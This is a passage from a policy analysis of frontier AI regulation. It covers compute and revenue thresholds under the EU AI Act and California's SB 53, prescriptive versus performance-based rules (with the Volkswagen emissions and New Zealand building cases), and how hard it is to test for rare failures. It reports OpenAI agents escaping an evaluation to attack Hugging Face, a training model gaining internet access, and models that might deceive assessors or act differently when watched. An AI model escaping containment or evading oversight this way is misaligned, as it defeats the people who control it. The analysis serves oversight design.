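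The hazard levels would determine how strict the safeguards must be, but someone would still have to decide which companies receive examiners. "The most advanced" is too vague to settle this, so Congress would probably also need a threshold for compute or spending. Federal policy currently relies on an accord that Donald Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and largely provides for measures such as internal and external safety audits.

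### When coverage begins

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some duties still concern the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, which it can usually work out before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the developer must also deal with systemic risks that stem from the model's development.

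A model that never leaves the company may fall outside these rules entirely. According to a recital of the Act, the duties do not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. High-risk systems are different because a provider can put one into service simply by using it itself.

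California's SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a model above the compute threshold. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but it also regulates internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. "Catastrophic" means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

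| Rules | Trigger | Earliest application |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification once the developer expects to pass the threshold, but most duties from market placement |
| SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars in revenue | Start of training, with duties on internal use |
| OpenAI's own policy, High | Measured capability | Security controls during development, other safeguards before release |
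| OpenAI's own policy, Critical | Measured capability | During development |
| US proposal of November 2026 | Development of the most advanced models | While the company builds the model |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

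How the AI Act applies depends largely on which models were involved. If they were unreleased, the exclusion for research before market placement probably applied, and the duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. If OpenAI was testing a version of a model already on sale in the EU, a regulator could argue that the break-in was a risk arising from that model's development or use. OpenAI could answer that the test version was a separate model.

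SB 53 clearly covered OpenAI, whose revenue is far above 500 million dollars. It also covered the activity, since a large developer's framework has to address models that get around oversight during internal use. But the law mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which would be hard to violate because of the word "may". Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation, and they give the maximum fine as a million dollars, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest firm that the framework duty covers.

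The Californian duty to report incidents might not have applied either. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and with an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception did not cover the agents' escape. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater risk.

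OpenAI's own Critical threshold had not yet applied to any model when the harm occurred, since Astra became the first in September. This was partly a matter of timing, but capability thresholds also have a more general problem. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and in this case the harm happened during a test. Safeguards that begin when the results arrive can't protect anyone from the test itself. A duty that already applies to the firm because of its compute or spending can require secure containment before the first test. The harmonised cyber threshold would not have covered the event either, because its formula counts the harm that human attackers do with a model's help, and no human directed this attack.

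The incident therefore supports the fourth view on when coverage should start, but coverage did not stop the break-in. California's law already applied before July, so extending it to more companies would not have prevented the break-in, though a stricter duty to contain models under test might have.

### Responses in Britain and at OpenAI

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including insufficient controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on companies' cooperation. It isn't guaranteed access to models before release or information about incidents, and it can't make a company act if it considers a model more dangerous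 than the company does.

The committee recommends a combination of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. This seriously limits entity-based regulation in a smaller country. Britain could make safety duties a condition of selling there, but that would give it little power over a model that a Californian company uses only in the United States.

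An international agreement could reduce the problem. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safeguards at their Manchester summit in November 2027. His proposals include human control, transparency about risks and independent scrutiny. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before then. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

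OpenAI published its account of the three stages, from sandboxed research to release, on the same day as the committee's report. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from July that a sandbox alone can't contain a capable model. OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems, cut frontier training off from the live internet and added several layers of isolation. Even so, on 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

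The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In that time, 1,000 agents each taking one action a second could take up to 35,000 more actions. They could also keep acting before the order, until somebody noticed that something was wrong.

Once a model is in internal use, OpenAI's employees can give it access to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk. thezvi reports that the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November will look first at training and internal use. They will check, among other claims, that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. OpenAI thus already accepts in practice that safety work has to begin before release, though no law requires it to let the assessors in.

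Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of this in legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline of 30 November would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. A government authority could block models that fail independent testing. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics in Congress consider this too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI.

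### A cheap filter before an expensive test

Critics of compute thresholds argue that developers can avoid them. Lenhart and colleagues note that better data, new architectures and improved training methods can make a model more capable without more compute. A developer near the threshold may therefore focus on staying just below it rather than on making its models safer. Some harms, such as bias and misinformation, also occur in models of every size.

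A fixed threshold becomes outdated even if nobody tries to avoid it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the EU threshold, and would be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, cheaper computers could bring many harmless models above the threshold. The Commission can adjust its guidelines more easily than the legislature can amend a statute, but Lenhart and colleagues expect the Commission to stay slightly behind the leading developers.

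Size limits have a similar weakness. A company with 20 employees could take a model whose weights are public, train it further on data about software flaws and end up with an effective hacking tool. The company might never come near 500 million dollars in revenue or a billion in research spending, but its size would make little difference to the people it harmed.

Defenders reply that compute and spending need only serve as a first filter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers release 2,000 new models a year and a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs 500,000 dollars. Testing every model would cost a billion dollars. If a compute threshold selects 40 of them, testing costs 20 million, and models found harmless can then be exempt from the stricter duties.

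This reply answers the complaint that compute thresholds catch too many models, but it does not help with the dangerous models they miss. If ten of the 2,000 models are dangerous and two of those fall below the threshold, nobody will test those two. The legislature would need another way to cover small developers. A quick automated test at 1,000 dollars for each of the other 1,960 models would cost about two million dollars. If it flagged 60 of them for the thorough test, that would add 30 million. The whole scheme would cost about 52 million dollars, roughly a twentieth of the cost of testing every model thoroughly, and would have a fair chance of finding the two dangerous models below the threshold. Making small firms and anonymous programmers submit their models would be much harder than paying for the tests.

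Passing the capability tests also shouldn't exempt a large model's developer from every duty. Lenhart and colleagues mention that developers may test too little, to avoid regulation or for other reasons, and that sophisticated models may learn to deceive their assessors. Deception can't change how much compute a model's training took, so if a large model scores surprisingly low, its developer should still have to guard the weights and report incidents.

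### The developers behind the two deployments

Deployment A, the hospital assistant that went from drafting letters to ranking patients, probably runs on a large developer's model. The fourth view would cover that developer long before the hospital bought the assistant. Under the AI Act, the developer would have to give technical documentation to the firm that turned the model into an office assistant. This might help the firm warn its customers, but the developer's duties would not cover how a booking office orders its waiting list.

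Lenhart and colleagues discuss a similar case from the law professor Claire Boine and the computer scientist David Rolnick, in which a teacher starts using a language model to mark students' work. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then takes on a provider's duties. Legislators could instead require the model's developer to reduce the risk, but the developer can't foresee every such use. If it had to train a separate version for each use it did foresee, the model would no longer be general-purpose. Deployment A therefore needs a rule about its use, whatever duties the developer has.

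This view handles cases like Deployment B best. If the developer is large enough, SB 53 requires it to manage catastrophic risk from the coding agent even though the agent has no customers. The federal examiners in the November proposal could inspect the agent's containment while the company was still building it. Under Amodei's outline, the company would have to assess the risks before its engineers used the agent, and might have to wait another two or three months before letting it work on the next model.

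EU law is less clear. The rules already cover the agent's underlying model if the company also sells that model in the EU. If the company uses the model only internally, the exemption for internal processes may apply. The company could argue that the agent merely helps its engineers, but a regulator could answer that the agent has become essential to the company's products because it rewrites their code.

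Coverage also depends on the company's revenue. If the company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations but had only $400 million in revenue last year, it would not need to publish a framework under SB 53, even though the agent would have the same access to the company's systems and could do the same damage.

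## Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based requirements

Once a standard covers a deployment, it must set out what somebody has to do. In Deployment A, the main danger is that the hospital's AI assistant ranks urgent patients too low. An authority could write a requirement about this danger in three ways:

| Type | Requirement | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | By 10 a.m. each working day, a nurse must read every referral in the bottom half of the list and sign the list | The signatures |
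| Performance-based | At most 1 in 100 urgent referrals may wait longer than two weeks | Waiting times, and which referrals the hospital counted as urgent |
| Management-based | The hospital must analyse how the ranking could delay urgent patients, adopt written controls, check that they work and revise them every year | The analysis, the plan and the evidence that staff follow it |

The prescriptive version is easy to follow and enforce. The hospital doesn't need an AI expert to comply, and an inspector can check the signatures in ten minutes. Prescriptive requirements suit problems with a known solution that works nearly everywhere, which is why wiring codes contain tables of cable sizes. But the nurse would have to keep reading even if a later version of the assistant spotted urgent letters better than she did. She might also sign the list without reading it, and the requirement doesn't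 help an urgent patient who is placed just above the middle of the list.

The performance-based version is closer to what patients care about, and the hospital can meet it with a nurse, a second program that checks the first, or an extra clinic. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explains the appeal of this flexibility in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review). Firms know more about their products and processes than any regulator can, so requiring them all to use the same solution will be too expensive for some and work badly for others.

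The management-based version is most useful when the dangers differ from place to place. In an eye clinic, the assistant might not recognise that flashes of light can be a sign of a detaching retina. A children's hospital would have other dangers. The authority can't list them all, but each hospital can identify its own. However, a hospital might do this analysis badly, and an inspector would need to know a good deal about hospitals and AI to notice.

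### Means and ends, narrow and broad

In the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of experts compared prescriptive and performance-based rules for industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. It concluded that people use both labels inconsistently, and it replaced them with two questions. Does the rule require a means or an end? And does it target one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro")? The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same report, gives examples of the four resulting types:

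| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Macro | Establish and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The nurse's daily check is a micro-means requirement, the two-week limit is micro-ends, and the hospital's plan is macro-means. A macro-ends requirement would be a general duty not to let patients come to harm because of the ranking. It prescribes no precautions, but the threat of a penalty can still lead people to take them. The committee gives the example of cleaners putting a warning sign on a wet floor, often because the owner fears a lawsuit. The threat is weaker when a firm thinks an accident will never happen, or when bankruptcy would limit what it has to pay.

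The committee objected to the usual labels mainly because many people call management-based rules "performance-based". Both kinds leave firms a lot of freedom, but a management-based rule doesn't require any particular result. A hospital could analyse its risks thoroughly, follow its plan and still keep urgent patients waiting for a month. Management-based rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they tell a firm how to manage itself. The labels also imply approval or disapproval, because "prescriptive" sounds rigid and "performance-based" sounds modern. A legislature may therefore think it is requiring results when it is mostly requiring plans and audits.

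This applies to several of the AI rules described earlier. EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI providers, consists largely of macro-means requirements, as does the part of California's SB 53 that requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework. The committee also classes safety-case rules as macro-means, although the UN's rules for driverless cars also set an end by requiring the car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

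The distinction between micro and macro is less clear than the one between means and ends because it depends on the problem being addressed. The committee treats US fuel-economy rules as macro because they set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and don't regulate the weight or engine of each car. But the same rules can look micro if the problem is climate change, since they target only one contributor to it. The scheme is still useful because whoever drafts a requirement has to name the problem it is meant to solve.

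Regulators also combine these types. The committee studied pipelines and offshore oil and gas in four countries and found mixtures of targeted rules and management duties. A hospital authority could likewise set the two-week limit, require a yearly analysis and keep requiring the nurse's check until the hospital had shown that something else worked equally well.

### The Volkswagen emissions test

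American presidents of both parties have favoured performance-based rules. But Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the case for them is still largely theoretical, because researchers have produced little evidence of how well they work. He warns that these rules can work badly when nobody can properly define, measure or monitor the performance they require, though he doesn't want to abolish them.

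The US limit on nitrogen oxides from cars is a performance-based requirement. Manufacturers can adjust the engine or fit any pollution controls, as long as the exhaust stays below the limit in a laboratory test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected the test. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and made them less effective in normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

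Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two worst cars had easily passed in the laboratory, emitting about 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of roughly 0.043. The university later identified both as Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

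Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and drew no conclusions about others. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts don't explain the high emissions. They also drove one of the two worst cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged about six times the limit but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a road test confined to such stretches would also have missed the problem.

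The EPA had seen a very similar case in the 1990s with heavy lorry engines, which Coglianese and the policy researcher Jennifer Nash studied in *The Law of the Test*. According to their summary in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, manufacturers had programmed the engines to meet the limit at the speeds and loads of the official test, and to save fuel at the expense of emissions during long journeys. The lorries emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed that they had done anything illegal and settled for 83 million dollars in 1998. Volkswagen began selling its test-detecting cars about ten years later.

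Volkswagen's software could also have defeated a prescriptive rule requiring a particular catalyst, because it turned equipment down without removing it. The fraud therefore does not show that prescriptive rules work better. US law already prohibited such software, which the EPA calls a "defeat device", and Volkswagen broke that rule for years. The rules were not much use while regulators relied on a test whose conditions the manufacturer knew in advance. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices.

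A firm can also defeat the aim of a requirement without breaking the law. Suppose the hospital receives 600 urgent referrals a year and 12 of them wait longer than two weeks, which is twice the permitted rate. It could treat six of those patients sooner, or it could reclassify seven of the 12 as routine. Reclassifying them would leave 5 late referrals out of 593 and bring the hospital within the limit on paper. An authority can make this harder by having outside doctors decide which referrals are urgent, but that takes money and doctors' time.

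Even an honest firm may cause harm that the requirement doesn't measure. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. Early US rules required only that children couldn't open the bottles. Many adults also had trouble opening them, so they left them open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could use the bottles. Similarly, the hospital might meet its limit for urgent referrals by delaying routine ones, including some that a doctor had wrongly marked as routine.

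### New Zealand's leaky buildings

*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (Peter May, 2004) examines four attempts to move away from prescriptive rules. The best known is New Zealand's reform of building regulation. The old system gave builders little scope to use cheaper methods, and a 1986 review had found it fragmented and expensive to comply with. The Building Act 1991 replaced much of the old detail with broad objectives, such as protecting health, stopping the spread of fire and giving disabled people access.

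The new system relied on several bodies to check the results. A Building Industry Authority, funded by fees from developers, worked out the details and approved private certifiers. Local councils were responsible for enforcing the code but had to accept a private certifier's word that a building met it. The Act did not require inspections during construction, and it left buyers largely responsible for protecting themselves.

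Builders used their new freedom to try cheaper materials, including flat wall panels and synthetic stucco. By the mid-1990s, some of these walls were letting in water. May reports estimates of up to 18,000 affected homes, as well as many blocks of flats. Coglianese, writing a decade later, gives a total of up to nearly 90,000 buildings, perhaps because more damage had been found by then.

An official investigation found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. No approved methods existed for making walls weathertight. Councils and certifiers therefore had to judge unfamiliar walls without a clear requirement or a reliable way to check them. Many certifiers were also poorly trained. Developers could choose a lenient council, then choose between it and a private certifier. A parliamentary inquiry blamed both the design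 of the system and the many people who did not comply with it.

After the scandal broke in 2002, owners sued councils, and several large building firms went into receivership. Certifiers were not allowed to work without insurance, so when insurers stopped covering them, some lost their business, including the second-largest certification firm in Auckland. The government set up a service to mediate between owners and builders. Both investigations nevertheless recommended keeping the performance-based approach.

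May largely agrees with them. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, so he doesn't think the performance-based approach caused the leaks. He thinks a prescriptive system would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis, and he cites Vancouver, which banned the method until Canada had updated its code. Vancouver is a weaker contrast than he suggests, because leaks there still damaged tens of thousands of flats. Still, New Zealand had removed much of the checking along with the detailed rules, and it could have kept inspections under any kind of requirement. An AI authority that let vendors choose among private assessors, with no agreed way to test a medical assistant, would repeat most of New Zealand's arrangement.

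May's cases of fire and nuclear safety show how hard it can be to define and measure a result. Engineers can show that a building is safe by modelling how it would perform in a set of fire scenarios, but the models are uncertain, partly because nobody can reliably predict how people will behave. Somebody also has to decide how many deaths are acceptable. In one survey of officials who help to write US building codes, only 20 per cent felt comfortable giving a number. At nuclear plants, regulators began to track measurable signs of trouble, such as unplanned shutdowns. Sixty per cent of the regulator's staff who answered questions about the new approach expected it to reduce safety margins.

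May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. His cases support this, but he chose them to show contrasts and relied on official documents and other secondary sources. They show how such rules can fail, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether prescriptive rules would have done better in the same industry.

### Comparisons in meat plants and factories

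May's fourth case, American meat, comes closer to a fair comparison because the same plants must meet several types of requirement. In 1993, contaminated hamburgers killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. Rules introduced from 1997 give each plant a management-based duty to work out where contamination could occur and monitor those points. Plants must also carry out prescribed tasks such as cleaning, and their meat must meet a limit on salmonella.

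Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation*, used a national survey of meat and poultry plants. They found that, except in chicken slaughter, the prescribed tasks cost 160 to 500 per cent more than letting plants meet standards with technology of their choice. A result that costs a plant 10,000 dollars by its own method would cost between 26,000 and 60,000 dollars by the prescribed one. They also found that the rules favoured large, specialised plants over small ones.

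In the second study, *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (2009), Ollinger and Moore measured safety by the share of samples that tested positive for salmonella. They attribute about a third of the reduction in positive samples to the prescribed processes and about two-thirds to what managers did on their own initiative, such as buying better equipment. But in about a quarter of plants, the prescribed processes accounted for at least half of contamination control. These processes may therefore matter most in plants whose managers would otherwise do little.

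The two-thirds figure is weaker support for performance-based rules than it may appear. Managers may have bought the equipment to meet the salmonella limit, to keep a large customer or for both reasons, and the study did not separate these motives. It also left out the performance standards themselves. Plants were not randomly assigned to different rules, so well-run plants may have had both better equipment and cleaner meat for other reasons.

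The management-based part of the system has also had failures. May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001, where government inspectors took no action. In the summer of 2002, the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat (about 8,600 tonnes) after a disease outbreak. Many inspectors lacked the microbiological training to judge a plant's safety system. They had learned to examine carcasses, but the new rules required them to check whether a company's analysis made sense.

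*Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) found more encouraging results for management-based rules on toxic chemicals, which 14 US states had adopted. The rules required plants to review their processes and plan reductions, but did not specify how much to reduce. Plants covered by the rules cut their releases by more than plants elsewhere. However, the plants reported their own figures, and the study did not compare management-based rules with a prescriptive or performance-based alternative.

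This is thin evidence for choosing between three types of regulation that governments use every day. The National Academies committee likewise found that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. Its case studies describe how regulators combine the types, but they can't isolate the effect of each. The evidence is weakest for catastrophes, because a regulator may not see enough of them, even over decades, to know whether a rule has helped.

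### How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

A performance-based requirement for a rare failure needs a very large amount of evidence. Earlier sections used the rule that n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. We look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

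(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Failures during the test raise the number:

| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
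|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |

Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. Even a system ten times safer has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a system much safer than required, or pay for a longer test.

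The earlier figure of 300 million miles for driverless cars falls to 275 million if human drivers have 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles instead of one. One fatal accident during that driving would raise the 275 million to about 435 million. The cars must also run the same software throughout, or the manufacturer must show that its updates did not make them more dangerous.

Suppose the authority required that the assistant's ranking in Deployment A cause less than one death per 100,000 referrals. The hospital receives 6,000 referrals a year, so to show that it met this limit it would need 50 years, or 300,000 referrals, without such a death. If 400 similar hospitals pooled their records, they would reach that number in about six and a half weeks, which is a strong argument for central reporting. But somebody would have to recognise each death as the result of a bad ranking, and a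 patient who dies while waiting may look like an ordinary case of a serious illness.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. However many laboratory tests Volkswagen's cars passed, the results would have revealed little about their emissions on motorways. Similarly, a hospital that tests the assistant on neatly typed letters learns little about how it handles hurried notes from an out-of-hours doctor. If the hospital runs the same 3,000 letters a hundred times each, it has 300,000 results but has still tested only 3,000 different letters. And if someone deliberately looks for wording that fools the assistant, the average failure rate on ordinary letters is little help in predicting how soon they will find it.

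When a harm is too rare to measure reliably, an authority can set the requirement on something more common. Late appointments happen far more often than deaths from late appointments, so the two-week limit can produce useful evidence within a year. Whether to use such a substitute depends on how closely it is linked to the harm. The National Academies committee recommends collecting data on near misses and other early signs of trouble, but warns that these may not be related closely enough to major accidents to serve as enforceable limits.

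Where no good substitute exists, regulators usually have to set requirements for means. They can require known precautions, make the organisation look for its own dangers, or demand stricter development methods for more critical software, as standards with "integrity levels" do. According to the National Academies, management-based rules for catastrophic risks rest on the presumption that constant attention makes accidents less likely, even if nobody can prove it. This presumption is reasonable in a competent organisation with an honest regulator, but much weaker in one that treats the analysis as paperwork, as happened during the four years spent on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

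### Principles first, rules later

In frontier AI, the worst failures are rare or have never happened, and nobody knows yet which precautions work best. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific requirements should be under these conditions. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities according to a particular protocol. A requirement can be general or specific whether it concerns means or ends. "Test your models thoroughly" is a principle about means, while the hospital's limit of 1 in 100 is a specific rule about an end.

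Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, which are easier to adapt, although some requirements could already be specific. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, the requirements should probably become more specific. The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

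- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

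Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The last assumption seems to hold for a company with a large legal department, but it would not hold for the hospital in Deployment A. Small organisations often want to know exactly what to do. The proposal is therefore much better suited to a handful of developers than to thousands of deployers. Kaplow's cost argument supports this, since the cost of drafting a detailed rule for a few companies is spread over few cases.

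One objection to principles is that regulators who lack expertise may not be able to tell whether a developer's practices satisfy them. Judging whether a sandbox can contain a capable model may take as much knowledge as writing a rule about sandboxes. New Zealand's councils had a flexible building code and could not tell whether walls were sound, and American meat inspectors had similar trouble judging safety plans. Developers have the best knowledge, but they also have a reason to interpret the principles in their own favour.

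Schuett and colleagues can reply that ignorant regulators would write bad detailed rules too, and that a bad rule may be harder to correct than a bad judgement. A bad rule could also give developers an excuse to stop looking for something better. That is fair, but it makes their second and third recommendations essential, because a government that adopts the principles and postpones the oversight has mostly left developers to regulate themselves.

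Practice in 2025 and 2026 has followed the first recommendation much more closely than the second. The AI Act's duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models are broad, though a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. SB 53 lets each developer decide most of the content of its safety framework.

Close oversight by Britain's AI Security Institute and by the outside assessors at OpenAI has mostly depended on the companies' consent. The US proposals for federal examiners and hazard levels would come closer to what Schuett and colleagues had in mind, but they have not been adopted. Amodei's proposed waiting period for powerful new models, which would be a very specific rule, has not been adopted either.

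A few specific rules may already be worth writing for cases like Deployment B, the coding agent that a developer uses only inside its own network. For example, a rule might forbid any connection between the agent and the live internet. An inspector can check network settings before anything goes wrong, without understanding how the model works. The rule would not guarantee safety, because a faulty setting can open a connection by accident, as happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

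A performance-based rule for Deployment B would be harder to trust. If the limit were one escape per 100,000 tasks, a developer with 1,000 agents that each complete ten tasks a day could collect 300,000 results in only a month. But the next version of the agent might behave differently, and an agent that could tell it was being watched might behave well only during the test. The developer would also have to look for routes out of the network that neither the rule nor the test had covered. A management-based duty could require it to do so and to show an outside examiner what it had found.

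## Do coverage rules sort deployments consistently?

Supporters of lists say that a firm can look up its product and learn whether the rules apply, while an impact test leaves this uncertain. Researchers could check this claim by having two assessors independently judge the same descriptions of AI systems and counting how often they agree.

The count needs a correction for luck. Suppose each assessor calls a quarter of 200 systems high-risk. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 170 systems, or 85 per cent, their score is

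(0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.6.

This score, called Cohen's kappa, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The main studies of the AI Act's list did not use it, but they do show where people have trouble applying the list.

### Business software and the EU list

*AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, was an early attempt to apply the list. Working with partner companies, appliedAI turned the draft Act's classification rules into four questions and applied them to 106 AI systems from a public library of examples. It rated 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not place the other 42 (40 per cent). Depending on how those 42 were classified, between 18 and 58 per cent of all the systems would have been high-risk.

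The list clearly classified most systems in some departments. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. In accounting and finance, however, seven of the ten were unclear. One common doubt was whether a company legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. Another was whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair can be a "safety component" if it isn't part of the machine.

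These results are now mainly of historical interest because the legislature later added the exemption in Article 6(3) and, in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that some of the doubt came from descriptions of the systems that lacked detail. According to the original study, officials in Brussels thought most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

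A larger study from 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used votes from five language models to assign risk classes to 2,451 uses of AI offered by 628 German start-ups. Two people then checked the results. The institute gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 start-ups, or 11 per cent, and rated 142 of the remaining 559 high-risk.

The models and the reviewers agreed on 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 90 per cent. In 49 of the 58 disagreements, the models rated a start-up high-risk and the reviewers considered it low-risk. But the reviewers saw the models' labels before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree. When the reviewers disagreed with a label, they discussed the case and chose the "most reasonable" class. The institute doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed with each other.

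The two studies used different samples and methods, so the fall from 40 to 11 per cent does not show that the law became clearer. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which probably requires more judgement than any other part of the list. They found that the same function can fall into different classes. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it also considers employees' characteristics.

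Firms can find it hard to classify their own AI systems, even though they know them better than an outside reviewer does. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, asked 78 employees of one very large company to classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. They watched 11 employees use it and left the other 67 to use it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law requires a third party to assess the product, which can be hard to answer without knowing that law in detail. Several of the employees they watched made mistakes about prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for.

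The employees classified different systems, so the study can't show whether two employees would classify the same system the same way. They also worked for a company with more than 100,000 staff, and a small firm might do worse.

Automated classification is also less reliable where boundaries are vague. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model with access to reference texts scored 0.85 out of 1 at recognising high-risk scenarios, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It did worse at separating the two lowest classes, which the Act defines less clearly. The test measures whether a program reproduces the labels in a dataset, so even if a program scores well, two authorities could still disagree about a real product.

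### Sixteen arbitration institutions and one entry

People can argue at length over a single entry on the list. Annex III covers AI that helps courts research facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. This includes arbitration, in which the parties agree to let private arbitrators decide their dispute instead of a court. The Commission's draft guidelines count arbitration institutions among the bodies concerned.

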